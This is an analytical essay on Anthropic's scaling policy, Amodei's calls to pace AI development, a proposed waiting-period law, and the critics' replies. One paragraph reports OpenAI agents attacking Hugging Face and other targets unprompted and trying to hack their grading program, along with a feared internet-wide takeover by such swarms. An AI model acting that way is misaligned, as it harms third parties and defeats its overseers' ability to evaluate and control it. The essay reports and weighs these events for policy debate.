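The deadlines for the middle column are not in the policy but in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Some of the work began long before the threshold was crossed. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had launched the security projects. Crossing the threshold therefore seems to have changed less inside the company than the word suggests.

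Even the firmest promises in the policy bind Anthropic only until its board amends them. The board must consult the trust first, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but does not assess the quality of the results.

### When Anthropic would have to delay

In February Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described the change as abandoning a commitment "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous".

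The remaining commitment is in an appendix, which describes two situations in which Anthropic would have to delay development. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument. It would then wait until it was at least as safe as they were.

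The rules would slow Anthropic if it were far ahead, or if everyone else were already being careful. Neither condition seems to hold now. OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's in mid-November, and nobody has shown that every leading developer can make the required argument. The rules don't require a delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

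### From June to September

In June, Anthropic publicly took the same view, writing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The company expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did too. Fortune overstated this as a call for an industrywide pause. Anthropic said that no system existed for checking whether others had stopped, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It wrote that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that was missing.

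OpenAI argued that same week that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic was right to warn people but had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Giansiracusa, one of the sceptical academics, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it.

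On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's argument that society "may need the option to buy time" for security and oversight. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observed that people's views on whether to pace AI depend heavily on how fast they expect it to improve by default. METR's later finding of a doubling should therefore have changed some of those views.

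On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He justified this by saying that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was writing about the whole industry, but his description fits the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report much better than the public one, which was only four weeks old.

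Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such behaviour from them. He argued that even an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the danger.

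Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, common limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which adds scrutiny but doesn't by itself slow AI development. Amodei noted that the second would need government support, since some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

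Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Giansiracusa had wrongly predicted Musk's response, but may still be right about his actions. None of the endorsements included a way to verify a slowdown, which had been Anthropic's condition in June.

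### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing and audits, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

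Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help improve future ones, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards were not satisfactory by January.

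Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". If all progress at Anthropic stopped for those six weeks and ran at twice the old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, the year's average would still be 1.77 times the old pace. The delay's true effect is smaller, because researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. To bring the average back to the old pace, Anthropic would have to stop all work for half of every year.

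### What a waiting period would do

A wait before a new model can help with research doesn't stop the research. Staff keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given it. If the new model would make progress *g* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by

*W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days. With a 60-day wait and a model that would double the pace, the company does 30 days' worth of the faster work during the wait, and so ends up 30 days behind.

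| Effect of the new model on the pace | Days lost with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 times | 11 | 48 | 72 |

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled over the past year because of two much stronger models, each making progress about 1.4 times as fast, the proposed legal wait would have delayed the company by 18 to 26 days per model, or five to seven and a half weeks in total. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would have delayed it by about eight days for both models.

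The rule also does not address the existing doubling in the pace of progress. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company moving at twice its earlier rate makes as much progress as it once made in four to six months. Reviewers have as many days to check the new model as they would at a slower company, but the models they will have to check next improve more during that time.

A waiting period of 60 or 90 days would slow Anthropic's present pace only a little, but it would slow an intelligence explosion fairly strongly, as long as companies obeyed it. If each model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, however capable the models became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

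Even if companies obey it, the waiting period could have little effect unless the law defines a "much stronger" model well. A company might introduce many small improvements, none of which triggered the wait. A rule based on general scores might also miss a model like Anthropic's internal Model 2, whose gains were mostly in research ability. Someone would also have to check which model the company's agents were using. That probably requires evaluators inside the company and detailed logs, so the waiting period depends on other parts of the plan.

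### Speeding up while asking others to slow down

Headlines charged Anthropic with inconsistency as soon as METR published its assessment. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubled speed with Amodei's calls for restraint. The charge is less damning because most of the acceleration came before Amodei's call, which he made in mid-September, while METR's measurement covered the year to October. A company that discovers it is moving dangerously fast also has good reason to ask for a slowdown.

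Anthropic's next actions are harder to defend. It did not announce any measures to slow its own work until 11 weeks after the September essay. At twice the old pace, 11 weeks would bring about as much progress as five months did before. In the meantime, Anthropic released a record-setting model, told investors it expected to meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, and sold shares to the public.

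Anthropic replies that stopping alone would only change who leads. The near-tie with OpenAI supports this, since a rival that close could take the lead within weeks of a full stop. But the reply doesn't directly address the charge that Anthropic could have gone slower without stopping. If its models are improving at twice the industry's usual rate, it could give up much of the extra speed and still keep level with a rival that hadn't sped up. If OpenAI has sped up as well, the reply is stronger. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it thinks it can hold back somewhat on its own, and investors don't seem to have disagreed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

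The reply also assumes that it matters a great deal whether Anthropic is in the lead. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", but he concedes that a company that is behind can also do this, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026) focuses on this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic, by racing for the lead, pushes others to race toward superintelligence too, and he considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

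Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company winning the race should not set its pace. The objection also applies to the reply, because Anthropic profits from continuing and is also the judge of whether stopping would do any good. Anthropic may be right about the competition, but this conflict of interest is a strong argument for letting somebody else decide, which Amodei's proposed law would partly do.

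A law would take time, though. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. If Congress took a year to act, Anthropic would in that time make as much progress as it used to make in two years. Only Anthropic's voluntary measures can affect the next few models, and they are much weaker than the ones it wants Congress to impose.

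### Too much regulation or too little

President Trump responded to the September debate by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. But Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The November plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

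David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would benefit it at its competitors' expense. Some of the plan fits that description. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and publishes risk assessments, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. But the waiting period would bind any company that built a much stronger model, including Anthropic. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that following the law should not shield companies from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for limits on state rules and protection from lawsuits.

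Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but doubts that a slowdown in one country could make the risks "very small", as Amodei hopes. He believes this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing its lead.

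Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two could make a great difference. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays a company by only a few weeks at its present pace, so such waits would take a long time to add up even to a year or two.
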